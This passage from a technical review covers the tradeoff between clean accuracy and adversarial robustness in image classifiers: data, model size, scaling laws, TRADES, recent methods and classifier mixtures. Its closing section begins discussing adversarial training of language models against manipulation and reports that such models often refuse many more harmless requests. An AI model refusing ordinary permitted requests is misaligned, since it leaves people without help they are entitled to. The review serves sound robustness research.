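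But the standard network in this comparison had no extra images. For the larger network in the table, self-training without robust training added 1.2 points. A similar gain would put the standard network at about 95.8%, still slightly ahead of both robust ones. The experiment therefore shows that a robust network with more data can beat a standard network with less. The remaining loss of clean accuracy at small budgets is probably well below one point.

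Robust self-training improved clean accuracy most when labelled images were scarce, which is also when ordinary adversarial training reduced it most. This fits the theory that part of the loss in accuracy comes from limited data. Raghunathan and colleagues leave open whether enough unlabelled data could remove the loss completely.

### Training on generated images

Diffusion models can supply extra images when no suitable collection of photographs exists. These models learn to turn random noise into new images that resemble their training images, and they can generate as many as robust training requires. A standard classifier can then label the new images, as in robust self-training.

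The strongest CIFAR-10 networks are trained this way, including the WideResNet-28-10 from 2023 with 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 2.7 points higher than that of the self-trained TRADES network in the table, which has the same architecture, and its robust accuracy is 4.8 points higher even though it was tested against stronger attacks. The two networks also differ in training method, so the generated images may not explain all of the improvement.

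As with self-training, comparing a robust network trained on extra images with a standard network trained without them probably understates the loss of clean accuracy. A fair test would train both networks on the same images and keep adding more until neither improved.

Generated images also can't replace an unlimited supply of photographs. If the diffusion model learned only from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, its output contains no information about the categories beyond what those images and the model's design provide. Any improvement from adding generated images then means robust training had made poor use of the originals. Rare kinds of cat or truck missing from the training set will probably be missing from the generated images too, however many the model produces.

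## Would larger models remove the cost?

Extra training images narrow the gap in clean accuracy between robust and standard networks on CIFAR-10 but don't close it. Part of the remaining gap could exist because the networks are too small to be both accurate and robust. Very small networks fail at adversarial training, and for some tasks theorists have proved that a robust classifier must be far more complex than an accurate one. Larger robust models have reached higher clean and robust accuracy. But standard models also improve with size, and the studies of the largest robust models don't compare them with equally large standard models trained on the same data.

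### Small networks fail at adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues trained a series of MNIST networks, each twice the size of the one before. Even the small networks could learn to classify the digits under standard training, but when the researchers trained them against PGD at a budget of 0.3, they gave the same answer for every picture. A constant answer is right for about a tenth of the digits, and no attack can change it. A network that can't learn anything better therefore loses almost all its clean accuracy and gains only a little robustness. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, estimate from the chart of these results that robust accuracy jumps from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reaches about 95% at 3 million.

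Mądry and colleagues explain the failure geometrically. A standard classifier only has to separate the training points, but a robust one has to separate the boxes of allowed perturbations around them. A straight boundary that passes between the points may cut through several boxes, and a robust boundary has to bend around them.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the wide network of Mądry and colleagues lost less clean accuracy than the small network of Tsipras and colleagues. This is only rough evidence that larger networks lose less of it, because the training recipes also differed. A shortage of parameters can't be the whole problem, because the robust CIFAR-10 network of Yang and colleagues was large enough to resist most attacks on its training images and failed mainly on new ones.

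### Accurate or robust, but not both

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) proves that a limit on a classifier's complexity can create the tradeoff by itself. In its first example, each of n features equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability 0.51 and its opposite otherwise. The simple classifiers are the linear ones, and the attacker can change every feature by 0.5.

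With 40,000 features, the total leans towards the correct label by 800 on average, with a standard deviation of 200. Random noise of up to 0.5 per feature typically shifts the total by about 58, but an attacker with the same limit per feature can shift it by 20,000.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all features | 99.997% | 0% |
| One feature alone | 51% | 51% |
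| Sum after rounding each feature to +1 or −1 | 99.997% | 99.997% |

Linear classifiers that add up more features are more accurate on clean inputs but easier to attack. With three features, clean accuracy is 51.5% and robust accuracy is 13.3%. For every classifier that adds up some subset of the features, Nakkiran proved that

$$\text{robust error}+(\text{clean error})^{\gamma}\ge 1$$

where γ is a positive constant that doesn't depend on the number of features. As the clean error approaches zero, the robust error must approach one. The conflict disappears as soon as the classifier can round, which undoes the attack as it did in the binary model of Schmidt and colleagues.

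Rounding is a small addition, so Nakkiran built another example in which robustness requires far more complexity. The input is a string of n bits and one extra number. The label is a function g of the bits, and g is so hard to compute that no algorithm running in less than exponential time does noticeably better than guessing. The extra number is ε when the label is 1 and zero otherwise. A trivial classifier can read the label from this number, but an attacker with budget ε can erase that signal, so a robust classifier has to compute g.

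Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature. He suggests choosing a g that is too hard only for neural networks of a particular size. Networks of that size could not be both accurate and robust, but a larger network could. This differs from the conflict that Tsipras and colleagues proved, which applies to classifiers of every size. The examples show only that model size could explain the tradeoff on photographs.

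### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke derived a minimum size for a very broad class of models. Fitting n data points generally takes about n parameters, one for each equation the model has to satisfy. They proved that fitting n noisy points in d dimensions smoothly takes about nd. "Smoothly" means with a small Lipschitz constant, so that a small change in the input changes the output only slightly. The theorem has three main assumptions:

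- The labels contain noise. Even the best possible prediction from the input has an average squared error of σ², which is above zero.
- The model has p parameters of limited size, and a small change in them changes its outputs only slightly.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function of a random input is nearly always close to its average. If the function has Lipschitz constant L, then for some constant c,

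$$\Pr\big[|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big]\le 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\Big)$$

Normal distributions satisfy this condition when the inputs have a length of about 1, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions, such as one for each class. If the model's average squared error on the training data is σ² − τ or less, then with high probability

$$L\gtrsim\frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

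where the symbol ≳ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are random and equal to +1 or −1.

1. Take a single function f, chosen before anyone sees the data. Its average is at least 1 away from either +1 or −1. By isoperimetry, the probability that f gives that label to a random input is at most about exp(−d/L²), ignoring constants.
2. About half the n examples have that label. The probability that f fits all of them is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
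3. With N functions to choose from, the probability that any of them fits is at most N times as large.
4. A model with p parameters can represent infinitely many functions, but rounding each parameter slightly leaves a finite list with log N roughly proportional to p. A smooth fit is therefore very unlikely unless p is at least about nd/L².

Suppose there are 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, and ignore the constants. With 10,000 parameters, the Lipschitz constant must be at least about 10. This minimum falls to 2 with 250,000 parameters and to 1 with a million. If a training example has a score of +1, a Lipschitz constant of 10 guarantees only that its sign won't change under ℓ2 perturbations shorter than 0.1. A constant of 1 extends the guarantee to perturbations shorter than 1.

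Later work has extended the theorem. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers models with several outputs and examples that depend on one another. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses the case of arbitrarily large parameters, which Bubeck and Sellke left open.

### How much does the law explain?

The law gives the minimum size a model needs to fit the training data smoothly, but reaching that size doesn't guarantee a robust classifier. Bubeck and Sellke construct a smooth fit with about nd parameters by storing every training point and placing a smooth bump of the right height around it. But this function is zero far from the stored points, so it may be useless on new inputs.

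The law also applies only to models that fit the training labels more closely than the noise allows. If 10% of ±1 labels are wrong at random, σ² is 0.36, and a model has to memorise some of the wrong labels to get its training error well below that. Memorising them doesn't improve accuracy on new inputs. The best possible predictor has an error of about σ² on the training data, so the law doesn't require that predictor to be large. Bubeck and Sellke suggest that stopping training at the noise level could avoid the limit. A small robust network may therefore fit its training labels less closely than a standard one without being less accurate on new inputs.

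Even when the law applies, it bounds only the function's steepest slope, called its Lipschitz constant. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data with an extremely small average squared slope, so a large Lipschitz constant doesn't imply that a model is fragile near most inputs.

Bubeck and Sellke call their estimates for real images highly speculative. Their law depends on the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary, which is much smaller than the number of pixels and hard to measure. For MNIST, they multiply an estimated 15 to 150 dimensions by 60,000 images, which gives about 1 to 10 million parameters. The networks in the MNIST experiment became robust at 200,000 to 3 million parameters, roughly as predicted and much closer to this estimate than to the rule of one parameter per example.

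Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness predicts that a robust ImageNet model needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, at least ten times as many as robust networks had at the time. This assumes 14 million images and a dimension in the thousands, but the usual ImageNet training set has little more than a million images, and one estimate they cite puts the dimension at about 40. With those values, the same formula gives about 50 million parameters, which many robust networks already exceed. So we can't tell from the law whether today's image models are too small.

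### When computation is the obstacle

Even if a robust classifier exists and a network is large enough to represent it, there may be no practical algorithm for finding it. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) proved that this can happen.

"Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints" first shows that a shortage of data is often not the obstacle to robustness. If a finite set of candidate classifiers contains a robust one, testing every candidate on the training data can find one that is nearly as robust. The number of examples required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but the search may take exponential time.

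They then constructed a task in which finding a robust classifier does take exponential time for a broad class of algorithms. The inputs look like ordinary high-dimensional noise except in a hidden, randomly chosen subspace, where the two classes are far apart. Someone who knew the subspace could classify robustly, but the distributions within it match so many of the statistical averages of ordinary noise that an algorithm gets almost no information about where it is. A simple linear classifier can still learn the task if nobody attacks.

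The proof covers statistical-query algorithms, which learn only from approximate averages over the data. Most common training methods, including gradient descent, fit this description. Any such algorithm needs exponentially many queries to learn the task robustly, regardless of the model's size and even if the answers are extremely precise.

There is no evidence that photographs hide their classes in this way. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports a simpler failure of training on an artificial task with simple and complex features. At perturbation budgets where robustness required both kinds of feature, adversarial training of networks 2,000 units wide produced classifiers with 50% clean and 50% robust accuracy, no better than guessing. Standard networks can learn accurate shortcuts on such tasks, so if adversarial training failed to find the robust solution,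 robustness would appear to reduce clean accuracy even though a classifier that was both accurate and robust existed.

### Scaling laws for adversarial training

If size does help on photographs, one can try to measure how quickly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255. They fitted the results with the formula

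$$\text{loss}=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The constant E is the loss that would remain with unlimited N and D. In the full version, E and B also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

As computation grows, model size and dataset size should increase at nearly the same rate. If the generated images are as good as real ones, the best use of a hundred times more computation is to train about 9 times as many parameters on 11 times as many images. By this standard, the previous record-holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it used. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same computation, beat it by about a point, with 71.59% robust and 93.11% clean accuracy. Using more computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained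 a WideResNet-94-16 that set a new record at the time, with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy.

They predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly with further scaling and level off near 90%, even with unlimited real images. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which they equate to 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. Their best model used a little over 10²¹ operations.

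The plateau is less certain than the estimate suggests, because the estimate extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude and depends on the formula. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a plain power law, without a constant term. For one set of generated images, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, while the two formulas with a constant give a minimum of 0.55 or 0.56 however much computation one uses. The plateau therefore results from including the constant. The estimate also covers only one family of networks and one training method. The evidence that further progress would take a huge amount of computation is stronger than the evidence for the exact ceiling.

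The study doesn't show how the gap in clean accuracy between standard and robust networks changes with size. Its loss combines performance on clean and attacked images, so there is no separate law for clean accuracy, and the study fits no law to standard networks. Going from the 79-million-parameter network to the WideResNet-94-16 raised robust accuracy by 2.1 points and clean accuracy by 0.6. If the same increase in size also raised standard networks' clean accuracy by 0.6 points, the gap stayed the same.

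### Perturbed images that people also misread

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that part of the remaining error comes from the test itself. AutoAttack had fooled their best model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, which can interpret images, labelled the perturbed versions of these pictures. The people gave the original label about 64% of the time on average, and GPT-4 did so 44% of the time. The people's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher on the unaltered versions.

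A perturbed picture counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers recognised the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid. In 39% of these, most labellers made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had made the picture look like another class. The rest no longer showed any clear object.

This extends the finding of Tramèr and colleagues on MNIST to the usual CIFAR-10 budget, where perturbations had seemed much less likely to change the label people would give. The benchmark still counts only the original label as correct, so on these figures a classifier that always agreed with the labellers could have a true robust accuracy of at most 92.7%. The limit could be lower, because the researchers examined only pictures on which this network failed. As on MNIST, a network could exceed the limit by keeping the original label even when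 people no longer accept it.

Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The 727 invalid pictures make up about 28% of its errors under attack. Some of them may have been hard to classify even before the attack, since the people also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate human accuracy at 90.46% on the full set of perturbed images, close to the predicted plateau. This estimate assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly. It also doesn't measure human robust accuracy, because the attack was designed to fool the network, not people. The match is suggestive, but it could be a coincidence.

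Invalid images may also affect clean accuracy. In preliminary tests, Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks during training can also create invalid images. A network would then learn to label some images that look like dogs as "horse", which could cause mistakes on real dogs. A larger network would only learn these wrong labels more thoroughly. Nobody has measured how much of the loss in clean accuracy this explains.

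### Training on web-scale data

The largest robust image models are trained on about a billion pictures collected from the web. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* makes this feasible by training mostly on images shrunk to 84 pixels across and using only two or three attack steps. The model trains on 5.12 billion of these small images, counting repeats, and then on far fewer at higher resolution. Its ImageNet robust accuracy of 71.0% was 11.4 points above the previous record.

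*Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applied adversarial training to CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. CLIP can classify a picture by choosing the category whose description fits it best, without training on labelled examples of the categories. Earlier work made CLIP robust by briefly fine-tuning a finished model against attacks. Wang and colleagues instead attacked the pictures throughout training, and claim robustness "at little-to-no cost in clean data performance".

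The following table compares these models and the CIFAR-10 WideResNet-94-16 with the standard models for which clean accuracies are available.

| Robust model | Clean | Robust | Standard model | Clean | How the standard model differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 73.7% | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.8% | Much smaller, no generated images |
| Billion-parameter model, ImageNet | 83.9% | 71.0% | Best of any design | 91.0% | Different design and data |
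| Robust CLIP, ImageNet | 74.8% | 60.0% | OpenAI's CLIP | 76.6% | Smaller, different data |

The models in each pair differ in size, training data, or both. The gaps on CIFAR-10 and for CLIP probably understate how much accuracy is lost to robust training, because the standard models are smaller. On ImageNet, the robust model trails the best standard one by 7.1 points, whereas all 30 robust ImageNet models that Bunzel examined trailed it by at least 9.5. Choosing the best robust model over the best standard one therefore sacrifices less accuracy than before. But the robust model's larger size and additional data could account for the improvement even if robust training itself reduces accuracy as much as ever.

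*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* includes one comparison that holds the data and training schedule fixed. The larger model and a somewhat smaller one both reach 83.9% clean accuracy, but the smaller one's robust accuracy is 69.8%, 1.2 points lower. If a standard model would have gained any clean accuracy from the same increase in size, the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training grew slightly.

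The claim that CLIP loses little or no clean accuracy also depends on the test set. The robust CLIP scored higher than OpenAI's model on sketches (68.3% against 61.0%) and on paintings and other artistic depictions of objects (91.3% against 89.1%). It scored much lower on ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually difficult photographs (46.1% against 77.5%). Training data could explain much of this gap, because another standard CLIP model, trained on a different set of 400 million pictures, scored only 46.5% on the same photographs. These scores therefore don't show how much of the difference comes from adversarial training.

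## Can better training methods recover the lost accuracy?

More data and larger networks can raise both clean and robust accuracy, but they are expensive. A better training method might raise both with the same data and network. Many methods, however, only trade one kind of accuracy for the other. They move a model along the accuracy–robustness frontier, the set of best pairs of clean and robust accuracy reachable with given data, model size and methods.

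A new training method improves the tradeoff only if it reaches a combination of clean accuracy and robustness that older methods can't reach at any setting. One way to test this is to train the same network on the same data with the new method and an older one, tune both models to the same clean accuracy, and attack them with the same strong attack. If the model trained with the new method is more robust, the tradeoff has improved. Few papers report exactly this comparison, but readers can often approximate it from the published tables.

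### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, built a training method called TRADES around a simple identity. A classifier can fail under attack in two ways. Either it mislabels the unaltered input, or it labels that input correctly but a perturbation can push the input across a decision boundary, where the label changes. Therefore

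$$\text{robust error}=\text{clean error}+\text{boundary error}$$

where the boundary error is the probability that the classifier labels an input correctly but the input lies within ε of a decision boundary. One TRADES network has 84.92% clean and 56.61% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its robust error of 43.39% consists of a clean error of 15.08% and a boundary error of 28.31%.

The identity holds for every classifier, so it doesn't prove that reducing one error raises the other. Zhang and colleagues gave an example where this happens. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into intervals of length ε whose labels alternate between −1 and +1. With ε = 0.1, there are ten intervals. The Bayes-optimal classifier predicts every clean label correctly, but every input lies within 0.1 of a point where the label changes, so its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that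 always predicts +1 has clean and robust accuracy of 50%, which is the highest robust accuracy possible here.

In this example, the true label changes within the budget, which the usual budgets for photographs are meant to prevent. The example shows that clean error and boundary error can conflict, but not that they do on photographs.

TRADES trains a network to minimise

$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(x),f(x')\big)$$

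where f(x) is the network's list of label probabilities. The part before the plus sign penalises wrong answers on unaltered pictures. The part after it penalises any change in the network's output under attack, and Raghunathan and colleagues write it as a KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. PGD training compares the attacked output with the correct label. TRADES compares it with the network's own output on the unaltered picture and so needs no label for this part, which is why it combines easily with robust self-training on unlabelled images.

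The attack inside TRADES starts from a copy of the image with a little random noise added, then takes ordinary PGD steps. It can't start from the unaltered image, because the difference between the outputs is zero there and so is its gradient.

The weight 1/λ controls how much stability counts in training. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different values of this weight, at a perturbation budget of 0.031, and tested each network with 20-step PGD.

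| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising the weight moves the network along the frontier, trading clean accuracy for robust accuracy at a steadily worse rate. Between weights of 0.1 and 1, the network gains about four points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it loses. Between 3 and 5, it gains less than half a point. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, the same range of weights raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

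The average of clean and robust accuracy, which some papers use to score the tradeoff, is a poor test of a training method. In the table, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lifts that average from 58.9% to 65.8% with the same training method.

Whether TRADES achieves a better tradeoff than PGD training seems to depend on the dataset. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, trained the same networks with both methods and tested them with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28-10 reached 87.49% clean and 50.96% robust accuracy with PGD training, and 85.35% and 51.88% with TRADES, so TRADES appears only to have exchanged some clean accuracy for robustness. On Tiny-ImageNet, TRADES gave the same architecture 3.4 points more clean accuracy than PGD training at equal robustness.

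Testing against weak attacks can make a training method look better than it is. MART, a method related to TRADES, treats misclassified training images differently from correctly classified ones. In the same CIFAR-10 comparison, its accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack was 2.7 points higher than that of PGD training. Under the stronger AutoAttack, the two methods were nearly equal (50.89% and 50.96%), and MART's clean accuracy was 4.7 points lower.

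In the main experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a standard WideResNet-34-10 had 95.29% clean accuracy. TRADES lowered this by 6.7 points with a weight of 1 and by 10.4 points with a weight of 6, the two weights they used.

### Does adversarial training demand too much invariance?

PGD training and TRADES both push a network to give the same answer for every perturbation of a training image within the budget. Several researchers think this is more than robustness requires.

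*Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off* (Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2022) argues that adversarial training moves the decision boundary needlessly far from the training images in some directions. The model then mislabels clean images of other classes that fall in the extra space. The paper's method, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), adds artificial examples beyond the attacked images, labeled to keep the boundary from moving too far.

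Wang, Ye and colleagues quote 59.19% clean accuracy and 23.75% accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 trained with HAT on CIFAR-100. Their own PGD-trained ResNet-18 scored 56.56% and 25.02%. HAT is 2.6 percentage points better on clean images and 1.3 points worse under attack. This could be a move along the tradeoff frontier, but the comparison is rough because the two networks come from different experiments.

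*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang and colleagues, 2022) traced the excess loss of accuracy to the definition of robust error. Suppose a blurry picture has a 90% probability of showing a cat, and a perturbed copy has only a 70% probability. The usual objective trains the model to give the same output for both, so it penalises a model that gives the right probability for each. Pang and colleagues proposed comparing the output on the perturbed picture with that picture's own true probabilities. A model that gives the right probabilities everywhere then has no error, so the ideal accurate model is also the ideal robust one. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so in practice their method replaces the KL divergence with a distance between probabilities.

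This reconciles accuracy and robustness partly by redefining robustness. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, the Bayes-optimal classifier outputs the correct probabilities everywhere, so it has zero error under the new definition, yet an attacker can reduce its ordinary robust accuracy to below 1%. The new definition may still lead to better training, but we can only tell by measuring ordinary clean and robust accuracy.

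### Adversarial examples that raise clean accuracy

Training on adversarial examples can improve clean accuracy if robustness is not the goal. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales internal values using their average and spread over a batch of pictures. Clean and attacked pictures produce different averages and spreads, so one shared set of statistics suits neither. AdvProp, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps separate statistics for each kind of picture but shares the rest of the network between them. The network uses only the clean statistics for ordinary predictions, and its clean accuracy on ImageNet was higher than with standard training.

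AdvProp shows that attacked pictures contain information useful for clean accuracy, but it is not a defence. During training, the network uses the clean statistics only on unattacked pictures, so there is little reason to expect predictions made with those statistics to remain correct under a strong attack. AdvProp improves the accurate end of the frontier but not the robust end.

### Three methods from 2026

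The next table compares three recent methods with PGD training of the same network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Each pair lists clean accuracy first, then robust accuracy.

| Method | Network | New method | PGD training | Standard training, clean | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust alignment (April) | ResNet-18 | 83.69% / 47.94% | 82.92% / 46.74% | 95.09%* | AutoAttack |
| Threat-conditional network (September) | ResNet-18 | 87.44% / 45.16% | 84.07% / 43.10% | 95.09% | 20-step PGD |
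| Sparse fine-tuning (October) | ViT-B | 82.55% / 41.61% | 85.04% / 41.16% | 96.26% | AutoAttack |

*From the September paper, because the April comparison has no standard network.

*Robust Alignment* starts from an experiment on excessive invariance, which singled out the training pictures that a perturbation of only a tenth of the budget could make the network misclassify. Weakening the training attack on these boundary pictures barely affected robustness, and a suitably weak attack raised clean accuracy. Weakening it on the other pictures greatly reduced robustness. The method therefore uses a smaller, fixed perturbation for boundary pictures. It also attacks two altered copies of each picture, blends the results, and trains the network so that its output for the blend matches its outputs for the unattacked copies, blended in the same proportion.

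The method beats PGD training on both clean and robust accuracy, so it seems to improve the tradeoff, but only by about a point. An earlier method, which trains for consistent outputs on two attacked copies of each input, had already achieved most of that gain. It reached 83.42% clean and 47.72% robust accuracy, and its differences from the new method are about as large as the variation between runs. When Wang, Ye and colleagues added their method to one of the strongest existing training recipes, on a similar network, clean accuracy rose by 0.7 points and robust accuracy by 0.9. They claim the best tradeoff on CIFAR-100 based on the average of the two accuracies. Some rival methods in that comparison have higher robust accuracy but lower clean accuracy, and others the reverse.

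Hou and Liu (2026) used an idea similar to AdvProp's in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*. Their network receives the attacker's budget as an extra input. A small added module converts the budget into a scale and a shift for each internal channel, so the same network can behave like a standard one at a budget of zero and like a robust one at 8/255. Training draws a new budget each time, with extra weight on zero.

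With the budget set to zero, Hou and Liu report 93.85% clean accuracy, close to the 95.09% of their standard network, but 11.68% accuracy under an attack of 8/255. With the budget set to 8/255, robust accuracy rises to 45.16% and clean accuracy falls to 87.44%. A user could get both 93.85% clean and 45.16% robust accuracy only by knowing in advance which pictures an attacker had altered.

The results for the fixed setting of 8/255 are the fair ones to use, and they are still good. Hou and Liu also trained an ordinary network on a mixture of perturbation budgets, which gave almost the same clean accuracy (87.59%) but only 39.21% robust accuracy. Their method is about six points more robust with almost the same clean accuracy, which is the clearest sign among the three methods that training can improve the tradeoff itself.

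The evidence for this gain has weaknesses. The figures come from 20-step PGD attacks. Hou and Liu also ran AutoAttack, but in a comparison where the setting was allowed to match the attacker's budget. The gain does not hold on Tiny-ImageNet, where their WideResNet-28-10 kept only 21.82% accuracy at 8/255, even with the matching setting, while ordinary PGD training kept 39.61%. Their TRADES baseline also looks too weak. It had 3.3% robust accuracy at 91.5% clean accuracy, whereas Zhang and colleagues got 26.5% robust accuracy at almost the same clean accuracy with the same architecture.

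The October method, from *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026), adversarially trains only a few parameters of a pretrained network. To choose them, it makes one pass through the data and adds up how sensitive the adversarial loss is to each parameter. In ViT-B, an image transformer with 85 million parameters, the top 5% accounted for 67.7% of the total. The method freezes the unselected parameters, which is meant to preserve what the network already learned about clean images.

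Sparse training mostly fails to recover the lost accuracy. On ViT-B, it had 0.5 points higher robust accuracy than adversarial training of the whole network, but 2.5 points lower clean accuracy. On two other transformers, it was worse on both measures. It beat LoRA, which fine-tunes a network through small added modules, by about three points on each measure with ViT-B, and it used less memory than full training. So it improves the tradeoff for low-memory fine-tuning, but not for adversarial training in general. Wang, Ding and Wang acknowledge that the tradeoff remains.

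Another of their experiments suggests why freezing parameters doesn't help more. In the fully trained robust network, they set the 5% of parameters with the strongest adversarial gradients to zero. Robust accuracy under PGD fell from 43.60% to 3.70%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 85.04% to 29.82%. Zeroing a random 5% lowered each by only a few points. The parameters that matter for robustness evidently matter for clean accuracy too, so changing them for one purpose disturbs the other.

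### Combining a standard and a robust classifier

Instead of training one network to do both jobs, one can keep two and mix their answers. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, take the label probabilities g(x) of a standard network and h(x) of a robust one and compute

$$(1-\alpha)\,g(x)+\alpha\,h(x)$$

with α at least one half. The label with the highest mixed probability wins.

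The mixture works because robust networks tend to have high confidence in their correct predictions, even under attack, and low confidence in their wrong ones. The following made-up example uses α = 0.75.

| Picture of a cat | Robust network | Standard network | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | cat 0.70, dog 0.20 | dog 1.00 | cat 0.53, dog 0.40 |
| Unaltered | cat 0.35, dog 0.45 | cat 1.00 | cat 0.51, dog 0.34 |

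On the attacked picture, the robust network's lead is large enough to outweigh the standard network's output, even though that output is completely wrong. On the unaltered picture, the robust network is wrong by a small margin, and the standard network corrects it. Bai and colleagues proved that if the robust network's chosen label leads every other by at least (1 − α)/α under every attack within the budget, none of those attacks can change the mixture's answer, whatever the standard network outputs. Here the required lead is one third. The proof depends on mixing probabilities rather than raw scores, because probabilities limit the standard network's contribution to any label to at most 1 − α, while raw scores have no such limit.

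Adaptive smoothing adds a third network that detects signs of an attack and sets α for each image. On CIFAR-100, the system reached 85.21% clean accuracy and 38.72% accuracy under AutoAttack. Bai and colleagues reported that its clean accuracy was ten points higher than that of every model then on RobustBench. They also proved that some rule for setting α would make the mixture correct whenever either network is correct. However, that rule depends on knowing the correct label, so the proof shows only what a perfect detector could achieve.

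*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) drops the third network and increases the difference in confidence. It rounds the standard network's probabilities to 0 and 1. This reduces robustness only slightly, because that network usually already gives the wrong answer a probability near 1 when an attack fools it, and it raises the network's correct answers on clean pictures to a probability of 1. The method then passes the robust network's scores through a formula with three adjustable numbers, which shrinks narrow leads and widens large ones. The mixture gives the robust network's answer when that network's lead is above the threshold, and the standard network's answer otherwise. A search over 512 combinations sets the three numbers and α, with no further training.

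On CIFAR-100, this gave 7.86 points more clean accuracy and 0.87 points less robust accuracy than the best robust model that uses no mixing, a gain of about nine points of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy lost. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the TRADES weight from 5 to 3 on CIFAR-10, they gained only about two points of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy lost.

An evaluator has to attack such a system as a whole, because a perturbation computed for the robust network alone hardly affects the standard one and can make the mixture look safer than it is. For adaptive smoothing, the attacker also needs the gradient of the third network, since the easiest attack may be to make that network classify an attacked picture as clean and shift weight to the standard network. Bai and colleagues therefore tested adaptive smoothing with AutoAttack on the full system and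 with a version that also tries to lower α. The rounding in *MixedNUTS* removes a gradient, as pixel rounding did in the early defences that Athalye and colleagues broke, and the paper's tests use adaptive attacks that get around it.

These tests are stronger than those behind many single-network claims, but they are not equally conclusive for both systems. Bai and colleagues found that the third network resists the kinds of attack used in its training, but a new kind might defeat it. *MixedNUTS* has no detector, and its robustness depends instead on the robust network's lead under attack, though for most networks that lead is only estimated by attacking them.

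A mixture's clean accuracy should be compared with that of its own standard half. That half can use pretraining on far more pictures than the robust half, so part of the mixture's gain in clean accuracy comes from extra data. The system also has to run two networks. *MixedNUTS* assumes that the standard half is right on every clean picture that the robust half gets right. If so, the mixture can never be more accurate on clean pictures than its standard half, and it falls short whenever the robust half is confidently wrong on a clean picture. Raising the threshold removes those errors, but it also leaves more attacked pictures to the standard half, which an attacker can fool.

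## Does robust training also cost language models ordinary performance?

Adversarial training can also make language models harder to manipulate. It barely changes most of their scores on multiple-choice exams, but the trained models often refuse many more harmless requests, and some write worse answers.

Language models are only loosely comparable to image classifiers here. Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and changing even one is a visible edit. No norm separates harmless rewordings from changes of meaning, since adding "not" can reverse what a sentence means. Researchers therefore usually define the allowed attacks by type, such as adding text to a request or rephrasing it.

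The attacker's aim is different too. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robust classifier has to keep the same label when its input changes slightly, while a robust language model has to avoid harmful answers whatever the prompt. For a language model, the counterpart of clean accuracy is performance on ordinary requests, which falls when the model gives worse answers or refuses harmless requests.

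### Training against shifted word vectors

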